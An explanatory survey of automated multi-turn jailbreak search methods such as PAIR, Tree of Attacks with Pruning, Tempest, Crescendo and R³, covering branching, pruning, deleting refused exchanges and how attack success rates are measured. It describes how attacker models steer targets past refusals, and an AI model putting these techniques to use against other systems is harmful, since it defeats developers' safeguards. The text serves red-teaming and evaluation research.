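# Exploration and Exploitation in Branching Search over Multi-Turn Attack Conversations

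## What is searched when one model tests another over a conversation?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before a hostile user does. With language models, this mostly means sending messages and looking for replies that break the developer's rules, such as instructions for causing harm, or that show some other unwanted trait, such as encouraging a user's delusions. Doing this by hand is slow. In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) trace the automated form back to 2022 work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which one language model wrote the test messages and a classifier flagged the failing replies.

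Multi-turn testing uses whole conversations rather than single messages scored separately, because some failures appear only after several exchanges. A model may refuse a request sent on its own but answer it once earlier turns have supplied a harmless-looking setting.

### The loop between attacker, target and judge

The target is the model under test. The attacker is a second model that writes the messages sent to the target. The judge is a third model, or a simpler classifier, that scores how far each reply violates the target's policy. *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) scores replies from 0 (a safe answer or a refusal) to 10 (a fully harmful answer). *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of 0 to 100 and adds a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the attack has succeeded. Some judges return only a yes-or-no verdict. On a scale, an intermediate score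 marks partial compliance, meaning a reply that moves towards the prohibited content without delivering it.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe one round of the loop in *MT-JailBench*, a framework that rebuilds published attack methods from interchangeable parts. The attacker reads the behaviour under test, x, and the conversation so far, then writes a message qₜ. The target answers with rₜ. The judge compares the answer with x and returns a signal eₜ. A control rule uses eₜ to decide whether to go on to the next turn, rewrite the message just sent, restart from an earlier turn, or stop. The tester cannot see inside the target and works only from the text of its replies.

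The conversation before turn t is the history,

Hₜ₋₁ = (q₁, r₁), (q₂, r₂), …, (qₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁),

and the reply at turn t is

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁),

where M is the target and the bar means "given". The part after the bar is what separates a conversation from a list of prompts: the same message can draw a refusal at turn one and an answer at turn four. Zhou and Arel leave the history out of their formula for the reply, though their search does carry it along.

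The tested model's reply is usually a random draw, which matters for any search because the same message after the same history can produce different answers. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) sampled ten replies to each prompt and compared the highest and lowest judge scores. The two scores were equal for most prompts, but for nearly one in five they were at opposite ends of the scale.

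The other concerns memory. A chat model reached through a programming interface typically keeps nothing between calls, so the tester's program sends the whole list of messages each time. Novikova and colleagues point out that the program can therefore drop the latest exchange and continue from the point before it, while the attacker keeps a note of what went wrong. The target then replies as if the dropped exchange had never happened.

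### Why the space is a tree, and how big it is

Because the program can return to any earlier point, a conversation has many possible continuations and not just one. Suppose the attacker proposes four different opening messages. Each gets a reply, and there are now four conversations of one turn. Four continuations of each make sixteen conversations of two turns, and so on. After five turns there are 4⁵ = 1,024 complete conversations. Every reply along the way costs one query, meaning one message to the target, so the whole tree costs

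4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 queries.

The total is that low only because conversations share their beginnings. Replaying each of the 1,024 from its first turn would take 5,120 queries.

For a single behaviour, 1,364 queries is a lot but possible. JailbreakBench, the benchmark on which Zhou and Arel test, has 100 behaviours, which makes 136,400 queries and as many scores from the judge. Growth with depth is the worse problem, since ten turns instead of five would need 1,398,100 queries per behaviour. Jao and Lampinen run twelve-turn conversations with only two alternatives per open branch. A complete tree would still take 8,190 replies from the target, but their search uses 96.

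Even the complete tree would leave out most possible conversations. The four alternatives at each turn are only those the attacker happened to propose out of a practically unlimited set of messages, and each reply is one of many the target could have given. If the tester drew three replies to each message, the five-turn tree would grow from 1,364 queries to 271,452. Jao and Lampinen represent this by treating the test as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under chance. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the attacker's next message, chance enters through the target's reply, and the reward is the judge's score. The search therefore covers a sample of the conversations that one attacker would produce with the target, and even a thorough search can't make up for a weak attacker.

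### Refinement trees and conversation trees

Tree search can also be done without a conversation with the target. In *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), the attacker writes several variations of a request that the target should refuse. The search sends the more promising ones to the target, scores the replies, keeps the best attempts and asks the attacker to improve on them. Each node of this refinement tree is one rewritten prompt. The attacker receives the earlier attempts and their scores, but the target receives only the current prompt. In a conversation tree, such as the one in *Tempest*, each node is the whole dialogue so far, and the target receives all of it.

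The two kinds of search are easy to confuse because they use the same terms. Both have a branching factor (how many alternative next messages the attacker generates from each open branch), a beam width (the most branches kept after each round) and a depth (the number of rounds). Mehrotra and colleagues set these to 4, 10 and 10. In their search, a depth of 10 means the attacker rewrites a message for up to ten rounds, and the target receives each version as the start of a new conversation. In *Tempest*, a depth of 5 means a dialogue of five turns.

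A failed attempt in a refinement tree uses up a query but leaves the target as it was, whereas a refusal in a conversation tree stays in the history and affects every later reply unless the search deletes it. A developer can check a success in a refinement tree by resending a single message, but reproducing a success in a conversation tree also requires the earlier exchanges, including the target's own replies. Queries in a conversation tree also differ in length, since one sent at turn five carries four earlier exchanges with it. Jao and Lampinen compare their search with a rival at matched numbers of tokens (the word-pieces that a model reads and writes), which avoids counting a long query the same as a short one.

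A model can do well against one kind of search and badly against the other. A success rate from a refinement tree measures how the target handles a cleverly worded opening message, but not how it behaves after ten minutes of friendly conversation.

### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test behaviours for which the judge records at least one success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name suggests a fraction of attacks, but researchers report a fraction of behaviours. A search that fails on 40 messages and succeeds on the 41st scores the same as one that succeeds on the first.

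ASR@k makes part of this explicit. The tester attempts each behaviour k times, and one success is enough:

ASR@k = (behaviours with at least one success in k attempts) ÷ (all behaviours).

*SEMA-Auto* (2026) gives the same definition and adds a variant that limits the number of turns. It defines this variant separately because the turns of a conversation depend on each other, unlike separate attempts.

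If a single attempt on some behaviour succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This probability rises quickly with k, even when p is small. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries per behaviour and the other had one. At p = 0.01, 392 tries produce at least one success 98% of the time.

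ASR@1 does not determine ASR@k. For example, two targets can both have an ASR@1 of 20%. If one always fails on 20 of 100 behaviours and never on the other 80, its ASR@10 is also 20%. If the other fails one time in five on every behaviour, its ASR@10 is about 89%.

ASR@k doesn't specify how many queries an attempt uses. Zhou and Arel compare their tree search, *Tempest*, with two methods that follow one conversation at a time: Crescendo, which escalates gradually from innocent questions, and GOAT, in which an attacker model chooses among known techniques as the conversation proceeds. Against GPT-4, the success rate with one attempt is 31.7% for Crescendo, 46.6% for GOAT and 97% for *Tempest*. But a Crescendo or GOAT attempt takes 6 queries, while a *Tempest* attempt takes about 48. With ten attempts each, or 60 queries, Crescendo reaches 70.9% and GOAT 87.9%, so most of the 50-point gap between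 GOAT and *Tempest* came from the difference in the amount of searching.

Comparing such results requires knowing the query budget, the number of messages the search may send to the target for one test behaviour. Novikova and colleagues cap each run at 20 queries, including exchanges that the search later deletes, so their ASR@5 allows up to 100 queries per behaviour. According to *TRACE* (2026), the released protocols of Crescendo and of X-Teaming, which plans its attacks in advance, both allow three attempts per behaviour, but Crescendo caps each attempt at ten turns and X-Teaming at seven. At k = 3, Crescendo can therefore draw up to 30 replies from the target, and X-Teaming up to 21.

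### What success and failure of a search prove

If a search reports an ASR of 60% and every success is real, then for 60% of the behaviours it found a conversation in which the target broke its policy. A better attacker or a larger budget might have found more, so 60% is a lower bound on the share of these behaviours for which such a conversation can be found. It is not an estimate of the rate at which ordinary users will encounter failures, which could be far lower.

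The argument collapses if the judge is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result for a single attempt as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real violations that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. With α at 5%, TPR at 90% and FPR at 10%, the expected ASR is 14%, nearly three times the truth. Searching makes matters worse, because the search goes on asking until the judge says yes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred will, over 50 replies, flag at least one about 39% of the time if its errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster, so that figure is only a guide, but the size of the problem is not imaginary: Zhang and colleagues found that one method's 86.8% against GPT-4o fell to 17.6% when three judges had to agree. (Unanimity may undercount,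 so the truth could lie between.)

A search that finds no harmful reply is weaker evidence of safety than its number of queries suggests, because each message in an adaptive search depends on the ones before it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) therefore counts the entire search as one trial. If 520 independent prompts from a fixed list produce no harmful reply, one can say with 95% confidence that the underlying rate is below 0.57%. Treating 1,364 fruitless search queries as independent trials would wrongly put the rate below 0.22%. Counted as one trial, the search shows only that a fresh run's chance of succeeding on that behaviour is below 95%, at the same confidence level. Five independent runs with no success lower that bound to 45%.

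These bounds also hold only for the procedure the tester ran, because an attacker with different ideas would search a different tree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions more generally that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that results vary with the makeup of the red team and the number of attack rounds.

According to Kaur, a failed search can still be meaningful evidence that a model is acceptable if the tester knows how the search performs on other models. If a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the same failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring the real ones would require trying the search on a reference model known to be weak.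 Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the results.

### Exploration and exploitation

A budget of 60 queries covers about 4% of the 1,364-query tree, so the search has to choose where each query goes. It can send the next one to the branch with the best score so far (exploitation) or to a branch it has hardly tried (exploration).

Searching over conversations is like having one afternoon to find an out-of-print novel in a town with a dozen second-hand bookshops. The shops are branches, and the afternoon is the query budget. The first shop has three other books by the same author, which correspond to partial compliance. The shopper can search that shop's back room, guessing that the owner likes the author, or go to the next shop. Searching the back room leaves less time for the other shops, and the three books may not mean that the novel is there.

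Jao and Lampinen's framing gives the problem an exact form. The value of a conversation s, when the attacker always picks the best next message u, is

V*(s) = r(s) + γ · maxᵤ E[V*(s′)],

where r(s) is the judge's score now, s′ is the conversation one turn later, E is the average over the target's possible replies, and γ (0.9 in their work) discounts what lies further ahead. Take a branch that scores 0.4 now and nothing afterwards; its value is 0.4. Another branch scores 0 now and for two more turns, then reaches a full success of 1; its value is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The second is the better branch, but a search guided by present scores will choose the first. Nobody knows V* in advance. Exploitation relies on the current estimate of it, and exploration spends queries that may show the estimate to be wrong.

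Testing gives another reason to explore, which the shopper doesn't have. The shopper needs only one copy of the novel, and ASR likewise counts only the first success on each behaviour. But a developer trying to repair the target needs to know how many different approaches work, because blocking one may leave the others open.

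## How do tree and beam searches branch and prune?

The simplest way to use a query budget is to follow one line of attack for a few rounds, without branching, and start afresh if it fails. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the method that the first tree search extended, does this. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) run the usual loop of attacker, target and judge with a yes-or-no verdict. After a "no", the program adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker's record and asks the attacker for a better prompt. As in a refinement tree, only the attacker receives that record.

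Chao and colleagues call one such line a stream. They run N streams side by side, each for at most K rewrites, so the search sends at most N × K queries. They settled on 30 streams of three rewrites, or 90 queries. When they tested longer streams, successes were most likely on the first or second query and became rarer with depth. Past 50 rewrites the success rate fell because the attacker got stuck in a loop. They ran this test on Vicuna, an open model that PAIR broke on 88% of behaviours, so the results are little evidence of whether longer streams help against harder targets.

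The variety among the streams has to come from the attacker, because Chao and colleagues set the target's temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's choice of words) to 0 and the attacker's to 1. They also spread the streams over three sets of instructions, each asking for a different style of persuasion. One set alone accounted for 82 of the 88 behaviours on which Vicuna failed. With the search unchanged, using the open model Mixtral instead of GPT-3.5 to write the prompts raised the success rate on Vicuna from 69% to 88%. The paper gives 88% for Mixtral against Vicuna in one table and 93% in another, so a gap of a few points between two versions of a search may not reflect a real difference.

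### Tree of Attacks with Pruning, step by step

Mehrotra and colleagues add branching and two kinds of pruning to PAIR's loop, and call the result Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). Besides its prompt, each node of this refinement tree holds the record of attempts that led to it. The root holds the original request and an empty record. A round has four steps:

1. **Branch.** For every open node, the attacker reads that node's record and writes b new versions of the request.
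2. **Drop off-topic prompts.** An evaluator model compares each version with the original request and deletes any that no longer asks for the same thing. A question about cutting down a stop sign has gone off topic if it turns into one about repairing a fallen sign.
3. **Query and score.** The program sends the remaining versions to the target, and the evaluator, now acting as judge, scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
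4. **Keep the top w.** If no reply scored 10, the program adds each prompt, reply and score to its node's record. It then keeps the w nodes with the highest scores, breaks ties arbitrarily and deletes the rest.

Step 4 makes TAP a beam search, which goes through a tree level by level and keeps a fixed number of nodes at each level. The pruning is greedy, since only the latest score counts. Mehrotra and colleagues gave each branch its own record so that different lines of attack could run side by side. Step 4 can undo this, though. With b = 4 and w = 10, two rounds are enough for all ten survivors to descend from a single prompt.

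Step 2 deletes prompts before they reach the target, so they don't count against the query budget. Each one still requires a call to the attacker and another to the evaluator, and a full round with ten open nodes makes 40 of each before the target receives anything. A mean of 20 or 30 queries therefore understates how much computation the search has done.

PAIR is the special case with b = 1 and no pruning of either kind, so a poor stream gets the same three rewrites as a promising one.

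### The ceiling of 340 queries

The number of open nodes at the start of round t is 1 in the first round, b in the next, then b², and so on until it reaches the width w. Each open node produces b prompts, so a search of d rounds sends at most

Q = Σ b · min(bᵗ⁻¹, w), summed over t = 1, …, d.

With TAP's settings of b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10, the first round costs at most 4 queries and the second 16. The search then keeps 10 of those 16 nodes, and each of the remaining eight rounds costs 40:

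4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340.

Their paper gives a looser bound, w × b × d = 400, and a sum from 0 to d, which covers eleven rounds rather than ten and comes to 380.

The query counts they report are much lower. TAP averaged 16.2 queries against GPT-4o and 28.8 against GPT-4 on 50 requests for harmful information, partly because the search stops at its first success and TAP succeeded on 94% and 90% of the requests, respectively. Early stopping cannot fully explain the low counts, however. Against Llama-2, a small open model with heavy safety training, TAP succeeded on only two of the 50 requests (4%) but still averaged just 66.4 queries. Even if those two successes had used no queries, the 48 failed searches would have averaged only about 69 each, a fifth of the ceiling.

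Most of that shortfall probably comes from the off-topic check. With four rewrites per node, the tree shrinks from round to round if fewer than one rewrite in four passes, and the search cannot continue once no nodes are left. Mehrotra and colleagues report that most of the prompts the attacker wrote under PAIR were off topic, so heavy losses at this step would not be surprising. A failed TAP search may therefore have sent the target far fewer messages than its settings suggest, in which case reporting only b, w and d makes the search look more thorough than it was.

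Mean query counts also depend on which searches go into the average. Chao and colleagues average over successes only. They report 13.7 queries per success for an early Claude model, at a success rate of 3%. The other 97% of behaviours used all 90 queries, so the mean over every behaviour was about 88. Mehrotra and colleagues average over successes and failures alike, because a tester would use that many queries on a fresh set of requests. Their average is more useful for planning a test. The two kinds of average should not share a column in a table.

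Query limits also complicate the comparison between TAP and PAIR. In Mehrotra and colleagues' runs, PAIR never succeeded against Llama-2 and averaged exactly 60.0 queries, so 60 must have been its limit there, while TAP could use up to 340. This difference hardly matters against GPT-4o, where TAP succeeded more often than PAIR (94% vs. 78%) with fewer than half the queries. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests and PAIR on 24%, but TAP averaged 116.2 queries and PAIR 55.0. Some of the gap in success rates may be due to TAP's higher query limit rather than its tree search.

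### What branching and the off-topic check each contribute

Mehrotra and colleagues ran an ablation on TAP, removing one part at a time to find out which parts matter. The target was the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since superseded. The success rates are therefore only of historical interest, but the differences between them are still relevant to how such a search behaves.

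| Version of the search | Branching factor | Off-topic check | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 4 | yes | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic check | 4 | no | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching, 40 repeats | 1 | yes | 48% | 33.1 |

Removing the off-topic check more than doubled the number of queries, because every off-topic prompt then went to the target. It also lowered the success rate, though it is less obvious why sending off-topic prompts would do that.

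Mehrotra and colleagues attribute this to the limit of ten places in step 4. If the attacker writes more than ten off-topic prompts in a round, these can take every place, and the search deletes all the on-topic prompts. This requires the off-topic prompts to score at least as well as the on-topic ones. Ties are a likely way for that to happen, because a refusal gets the lowest score and a harmless answer to a harmless question should get the same. When most on-topic prompts draw refusals, the arbitrary tie-break therefore decides which kind survives.

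Mehrotra and colleagues also observed that the attacker was up to 50% more likely to drift off topic if its previous prompt had already done so. Keeping off-topic prompts in its history therefore didn't help it learn to avoid them. Without the off-topic check, a branch that has drifted tends to keep drifting, and its descendants inherit its history.

Both mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence that the check raises the success rate is weak. The fall from 84% to 72% is six requests out of 50, and a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five if the two searches were equally good. The query counts also don't quite match the published pseudocode. Without the check, the 14 failed searches should each have used all 340 queries, which alone would bring the mean to about 95, but the reported mean is 55.4. Nothing else in the pseudocode would end a search early. Perhaps some branches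 ended because the attacker returned messages that the program could not use.

Branching has a much larger effect, a difference of 18 requests out of 50, which is too large to plausibly be chance. A search with b = 1 sends far fewer queries than full TAP, so Mehrotra and colleagues tried to even out the comparison by repeating it 40 times per request and counting a success if any repeat succeeded. The repeated search ended up using more queries than full TAP, an average of 33.1 against 22.5.

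The unbranched baseline for TAP is a little odd, though. On the 26 requests where it failed, all 40 repeats must have run. Its mean of 33.1 queries over all 50 requests leaves at most about 64 queries for each of those 26, or 1.6 per repeat, even though each chain could have run for ten rounds. The off-topic check is the likely cause, because a chain ends as soon as its only prompt goes off topic. If half of all rewrites stay on topic, a single chain has a one in eight chance of lasting three rounds, while a node with four children has a 94% chance of keeping at least one of them in any given round.

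So the 48% comes from many very short chains, and branching helps TAP partly by keeping the off-topic check from ending the search. Mehrotra and colleagues give another reason. Separate runs that start from the same blank record tend to produce nearly identical strategies, and branching gives the attacker different records to work from. The ablation cannot separate these two effects, though testing a chain with b = 1 and no off-topic check would help. Mehrotra and colleagues' NeurIPS 2024 poster does label the no-branching version as unpruned, but the query count fits the paper's label better, since 40 unpruned chains of ten rounds would have used 400 queries on every failed request.

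Neither version removes step 4. The version the paper calls "TAP-No-Prune" still keeps only the ten best-scoring nodes after each round, so the ablation doesn't test whether ranking by judge score beats, for example, keeping ten nodes at random. Random selection would have taken no more queries than ranked selection.

### A beam over real conversations

*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel) applies the same pattern to dialogues. At each turn, the attacker writes B different next messages for every open conversation. The judge scores the replies, and the program keeps the K best conversations for the next turn.

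*Tempest* differs from TAP in how it ranks them. TAP uses the latest score alone, while Zhou and Arel add up the scores of the whole conversation so far:

Γ = γ(m₁) + γ(m₂) + … + γ(mₜ),

where γ(mᵢ) is the judge's score for the target's reply at turn i. Consider two conversations after three turns, with one place left in the beam. The first has scored 4, 4 and 0, for a total of 8. The other has scored 0, 2 and 5, for a total of 7. *Tempest* keeps the first, although the target has just refused to go further, and drops the one in which it is giving more ground each time. Ranking by the latest score would reverse the choice.

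Ranking by the sum makes some sense because the attacker can build on earlier concessions, which stay in the history, and may still succeed after a single refusal. But the sum scores only past turns, whereas the value of a conversation, as defined earlier, depends on what can still happen in it. Zhou and Arel do not compare the two ways of ranking.

They also discard conversations that "remain" at a score of zero or show very little compliance. If the search applies this strictly and drops every conversation whose first reply is a refusal, a target that refuses all the opening messages ends the search after B queries, and the tester records a failure on almost no evidence. The pseudocode contains no such rule. It only ranks conversations by Γ, so the search would continue with K conversations tied at zero. Zhou and Arel's example also suggests a more lenient rule, since the attacker is still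 writing at turn three to a target that has just refused outright, and the conversation ends in a success.

The branches of *Tempest* also share partial concessions through a common pool, which the attacker draws on when it writes the next message for any branch. When one branch does well, the program extracts the sequence of tactics that worked and gives it priority in the others. Sharing should save queries, since no branch has to rediscover what another already found. It also pulls the branches towards the same few strategies and means they are not separate attempts in the sense of ASR@k. If the judge wrongly scores a harmless reply as a concession, the error spreads to every branch. Zhou and Arel credit the sharing with part of the method's efficiency, but they report no run without it, so its contribution is unknown.

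### What the beam saves, and what five branches buy

The formula for TAP's ceiling applies unchanged to a conversation beam, with turns in place of rewrites. With four alternative messages per open conversation, a width of 5 and five turns, the first turn costs 4 queries. All four conversations stay open, so the second turn costs 16. From then on the search keeps five conversations, and each turn costs 20:

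4 + 16 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 80.

The full tree of the same shape requires 1,364 queries, so the beam sends about 6% as many. The saving increases with depth, because once the beam is full, each extra turn adds a fixed b × w queries instead of multiplying the total by about b. Ten turns would take 180 queries with the beam and nearly 1.4 million without it. The beam therefore leaves most of the tree unexplored, and the judge's scores in the first two or three turns determine which parts it skips.

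Zhou and Arel report that the success rate against GPT-4 rose from 41% with one branch to 97% with five. This is their main evidence that exploring several conversations at once is better than following one. It is hard to tell exactly what they varied, because the text calls it the branching factor and the chart's caption calls it the number of active branches. The distinction matters because a search with a branching factor of 1 is a single conversation of at most five queries, while a search with a beam width of 1 and four alternatives per turn can send up to 20.

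On either reading, the five-branch search also sends more messages, so the rise mixes the effect of the tree with the effect of trying more often. If a single branch succeeds with probability 0.41, five independent branches would produce at least one success 1 − 0.59⁵, or about 93%, of the time, which is already close to 97%. The 93% figure overestimates the effect of repetition alone, because behaviours differ in difficulty and the hard ones stay hard however often one tries. Still, the calculation shows that a rise from 41% to 97% does not prove that pruning and sharing contributed much.

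The 97% is also hard to interpret because the paper defines success in two ways. In the background section, an attack succeeds if any reply scores 10 or if the total Γ passes a preset threshold. In the method description, only a reply scoring 10 counts. With a threshold of 12, five replies that each score 3 would succeed under the first rule, although the target never came near a full violation. The paper doesn't state the threshold or which rule produced the reported figures. If it was the looser rule, the 97% includes an unknown number of conversations that would count as failures under the stricter one.

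According to the acknowledgements, an AI research system called Zochi formed the hypothesis, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, while human experts checked the code and results and made final edits. This may explain some of the paper's unresolved issues. The target models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1) are several generations old, so the result is better read as a finding about search than about any model now in use.

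### One name, several searches

Many testers run a search from a toolkit instead of writing their own, so the toolkit's default settings determine how much of the tree the search explores. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source library for red teaming, includes a version of TAP. Its documentation, Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.TreeOfAttacksWithPruningAttack*, lists a default branching factor of 2, width of 3 and depth of 5, compared with 4, 10 and 10 in the published search. With its defaults, PyRIT can send at most 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 queries per behaviour, less than a tenth of the 340 that the published settings allow.

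PyRIT's search differs from the original by Mehrotra and colleagues in shape as well as size. The original starts from one root, while PyRIT starts with as many branches as the beam's width. Once the beam is full, the original keeps 10 of up to 40 nodes in each round, discarding up to three quarters of them, and PyRIT keeps 3 of up to 6, discarding up to half.

The success threshold can differ too. The published search stops only at a score of 10 out of 10. The example in PyRIT's documentation sets the threshold at 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1, and an older version of the same class, also by Microsoft, defaulted to 0.8. Under either setting, the search ends as a success on a reply that the original search would treat as partial compliance and try to improve. A lower threshold raises the success rate while a smaller tree lowers it, so a tester who compares PyRIT's result with the published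 84% cannot tell which effect is larger.

PyRIT's version of PAIR differs even more from the published attack. In an earlier release, Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.orchestrator.multi_turn.pair_orchestrator* builds PAIR from the TAP class by setting the width and branching factor to 1 and the depth to 3, and turning off the off-topic check. This follows the special case that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, but it runs a single stream of at most three queries. Chao and colleagues ran 30 such streams on each behaviour, so a low success rate from one run of the PyRIT class per behaviour reflects only a thirtieth of the published attack.

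Another open-source scanner, garak, keeps the published branching factor of 4, width of 10 and depth of 10, but runs two streams. By default, it tries to make the target disregard its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which is a different test from a list of 50 harmful requests. A claim that a model "resisted TAP" is therefore hard to interpret without the branching factor, width, depth, number of streams, success threshold and number of queries that reached the target.

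## How does a search back up within a single conversation?

A beam search guards against a bad turn by keeping other conversations open. The alternative is to keep one conversation and repair it when it goes wrong. This is a form of depth-first search, which follows a single path downwards and, when the path fails, backs up to an earlier junction and takes a different one. The beam width is one, so the program never compares conversations. It only decides what to do about the latest exchange, and unless it stops, it has four options:

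- **Continue:** keep the exchange and write the next turn.
- **Retry:** delete the exchange and send a different message from the same point.
- **Go back:** delete the exchange along with an earlier one that the search had kept.
- **Restart:** delete the whole conversation.

An attacker can always write another message at any point in a conversation, so the search program needs a limit on retries. In a maze, by contrast, each junction has a fixed number of exits, and a depth-first search leaves a junction for good once it has tried them all.

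A beam of width one with a branching factor of 4 sends four messages at every turn and keeps the best, whereas a retrying search sends one message at a time and keeps the first that is good enough. If each message has a probability p of being good enough, the retrying search needs 1/p messages per turn on average, which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.1. It therefore tends to use fewer messages than the beam against a compliant target and more against a resistant one, where the limit on retries matters most.

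### Crescendo deletes refusals

The first well-known search of this kind is Crescendo, the gradual escalation method that *Tempest* used as a baseline. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) began by running it by hand in public chat products. When the target refused a question, they usually edited and resubmitted it, or started a new session if the product had no editing feature.

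The automated version follows the same rule. A separate refusal judge checks each reply for a refusal or a triggered content filter. If it finds either, the program deletes the question from the target's history and the attacker writes another. Any other reply stays in the history, even if it barely helps the attacker.

An experiment on the open model LLaMA-2 70b suggests why the history is worth protecting. Russinovich and colleagues estimated that the model would comply with a mildly sensitive request 36% of the time when it came first, and more than 99% of the time after one harmless request on the same subject. When they restored the model's previous answer one sentence at a time, the chance of compliance with the next request kept rising, except at sentences that mentioned how controversial the subject was. This was a single example on one subject, but it suggests that a refusal left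 in the history could make later requests less likely to succeed, and that a restart can lose a large gain in compliance.

Restarting has the advantage that a new run doesn't inherit the old one's mistakes. Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo ten times on each of 50 behaviours, clearing both the target's history and the attacker's between runs. Against GPT-4, the average run succeeded 56.2% of the time, and at least one of the ten runs succeeded on 98% of behaviours, a figure that depends heavily on restarts.

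Crescendo's published limits are ten rounds and ten rephrased questions per run. But in the pseudocode, a refused question uses up one of the ten rounds, so a run sends at most ten messages and the limit on rephrasing never takes effect. Novikova and colleagues also allow ten turns and ten retries, but they don't count a deleted exchange as a turn, so their runs can reach 20 messages. *PsychoPass* (2026), which analyses the shape of attack conversations, allows eight turns and two retries, and *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) allows ten of each.

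More retries do not seem to help Crescendo much. Zhang and colleagues ran it with up to ten retries per turn and 50 messages in total, and again with three retries per turn and ten messages. The smaller allowance did slightly better on three of four targets and about three points worse on the fourth.

### Chain of Attack looks for the turn at fault

Crescendo never removes an exchange once it has kept it, so if an early turn leads the conversation somewhere useless, only a restart can undo it. *Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that can delete earlier turns as well.

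It measures progress by how close a reply is in meaning to the test objective, using a model that turns sentences into vectors and compares them. After each message the program computes three numbers: S(t), the similarity of the latest reply; S(t−1), the similarity of the reply before it; and S′(t), the similarity of the reply the target gives to the same message with no history at all. The rule is then:

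- continue if S(t) is higher than both S(t−1) and S′(t);
- go back a turn if S(t) < S(t−1) < S′(t);
- otherwise retry.

Suppose the previous reply had a similarity of 0.5. If the new message gets 0.4 within the conversation and 0.6 on its own, the message is fine but the history is lowering its score, so the search removes the previous turn. If it gets 0.4 within the conversation and 0.3 on its own, the message itself is weak, so the attacker rewrites it.

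This diagnosis requires at least one extra reply from the target at every step. Yang and colleagues cap a run at 20 iterations, so a run that uses them all takes at least 40 messages. Their reported average of fewer than 20 queries counts calls to the attacker, so it understates how many messages the target received.

Yang and colleagues compared the full method with a version that follows a prepared script without adapting. On 50 behaviours, the success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 68% with adaptation and 28% without. But the adaptive version also rewrites its messages in response to the target's replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of going back. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure this effect either, because their component tests replaced going back with retrying so that parts of different attacks would be interchangeable. They found that control rules in general make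 a moderate difference and that the method of writing messages matters most.

### R³ keeps only a turn that beats the best so far

R³, the search in Novikova and colleagues' *Reject, Remember, Retry*, has a stricter standard than Crescendo for keeping an exchange. It keeps an exchange only if the judge's score is higher than the best score so far. Otherwise it deletes the exchange and the attacker tries again from the same point.

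Suppose the first five replies score 10, 30, 30, 20 and 45. R³ keeps the 10, the first 30 and the 45. It deletes the second 30, which only ties the best score so far, and the 20, which is below it. Crescendo would keep every reply that its refusal judge didn't class as a refusal. R³'s reference score starts at −1, so it always keeps the first reply, even a refusal that scores 0.

Each run has ten turns and a total of ten retries shared across them. Once the retries are used up, R³ keeps every reply regardless of its score, so the rest of the run is an ordinary conversation in which refusals stay in the history.

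A rising standard can block the search after a high score. If a reply scores 90 without counting as a success, almost no later reply can beat it, and the remaining retries are wasted. Novikova and colleagues saw runs stall this way. They suggest resetting the reference score near the top of the scale, or deleting an exchange only when its score falls back to the lowest range, but tested neither.

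According to Zhang and colleagues, X-Teaming uses the same best-so-far rule and restarts with a different strategy if the last turn fails. They combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's control rule and its way of rewriting failed messages. The combination beat the original Crescendo on 19 of 21 targets. On GPT-5, it succeeded on 38.7% of behaviours, compared with 25.2% for the original. Both exceptions were Claude models. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the combination succeeded on 24.5% of behaviours and the original on 30.8%. These results support the stricter rule, though the rewriting method changed at the same time.

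### What the attacker remembers

R³ uses a separate model to write the attacker's notes, a short summary of what the attacker has tried, why it failed and which directions remain open. Novikova and colleagues tested the parts of this design by removing them:

| Version | Deletes rejected exchanges | What the attacker knows about failed attempts | ASR@5 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full R³ | yes | summary | 51.1% | 6,092 |
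| Explicit feedback | yes | judge's explanation of each rejection | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| No memory | yes | nothing | 36.1% | 7,570 |
| No rejection | no | summary | 35.6% | 6,201 |

The explicit-feedback and no-memory versions give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether the attacker receives the judge's explanation. Both delete the same kind of exchange and give the attacker the rest of the conversation. The explicit-feedback version scores 12 points higher. Novikova and colleagues think that without the explanation the attacker repeats similar messages, which fits the no-memory version's higher token count.

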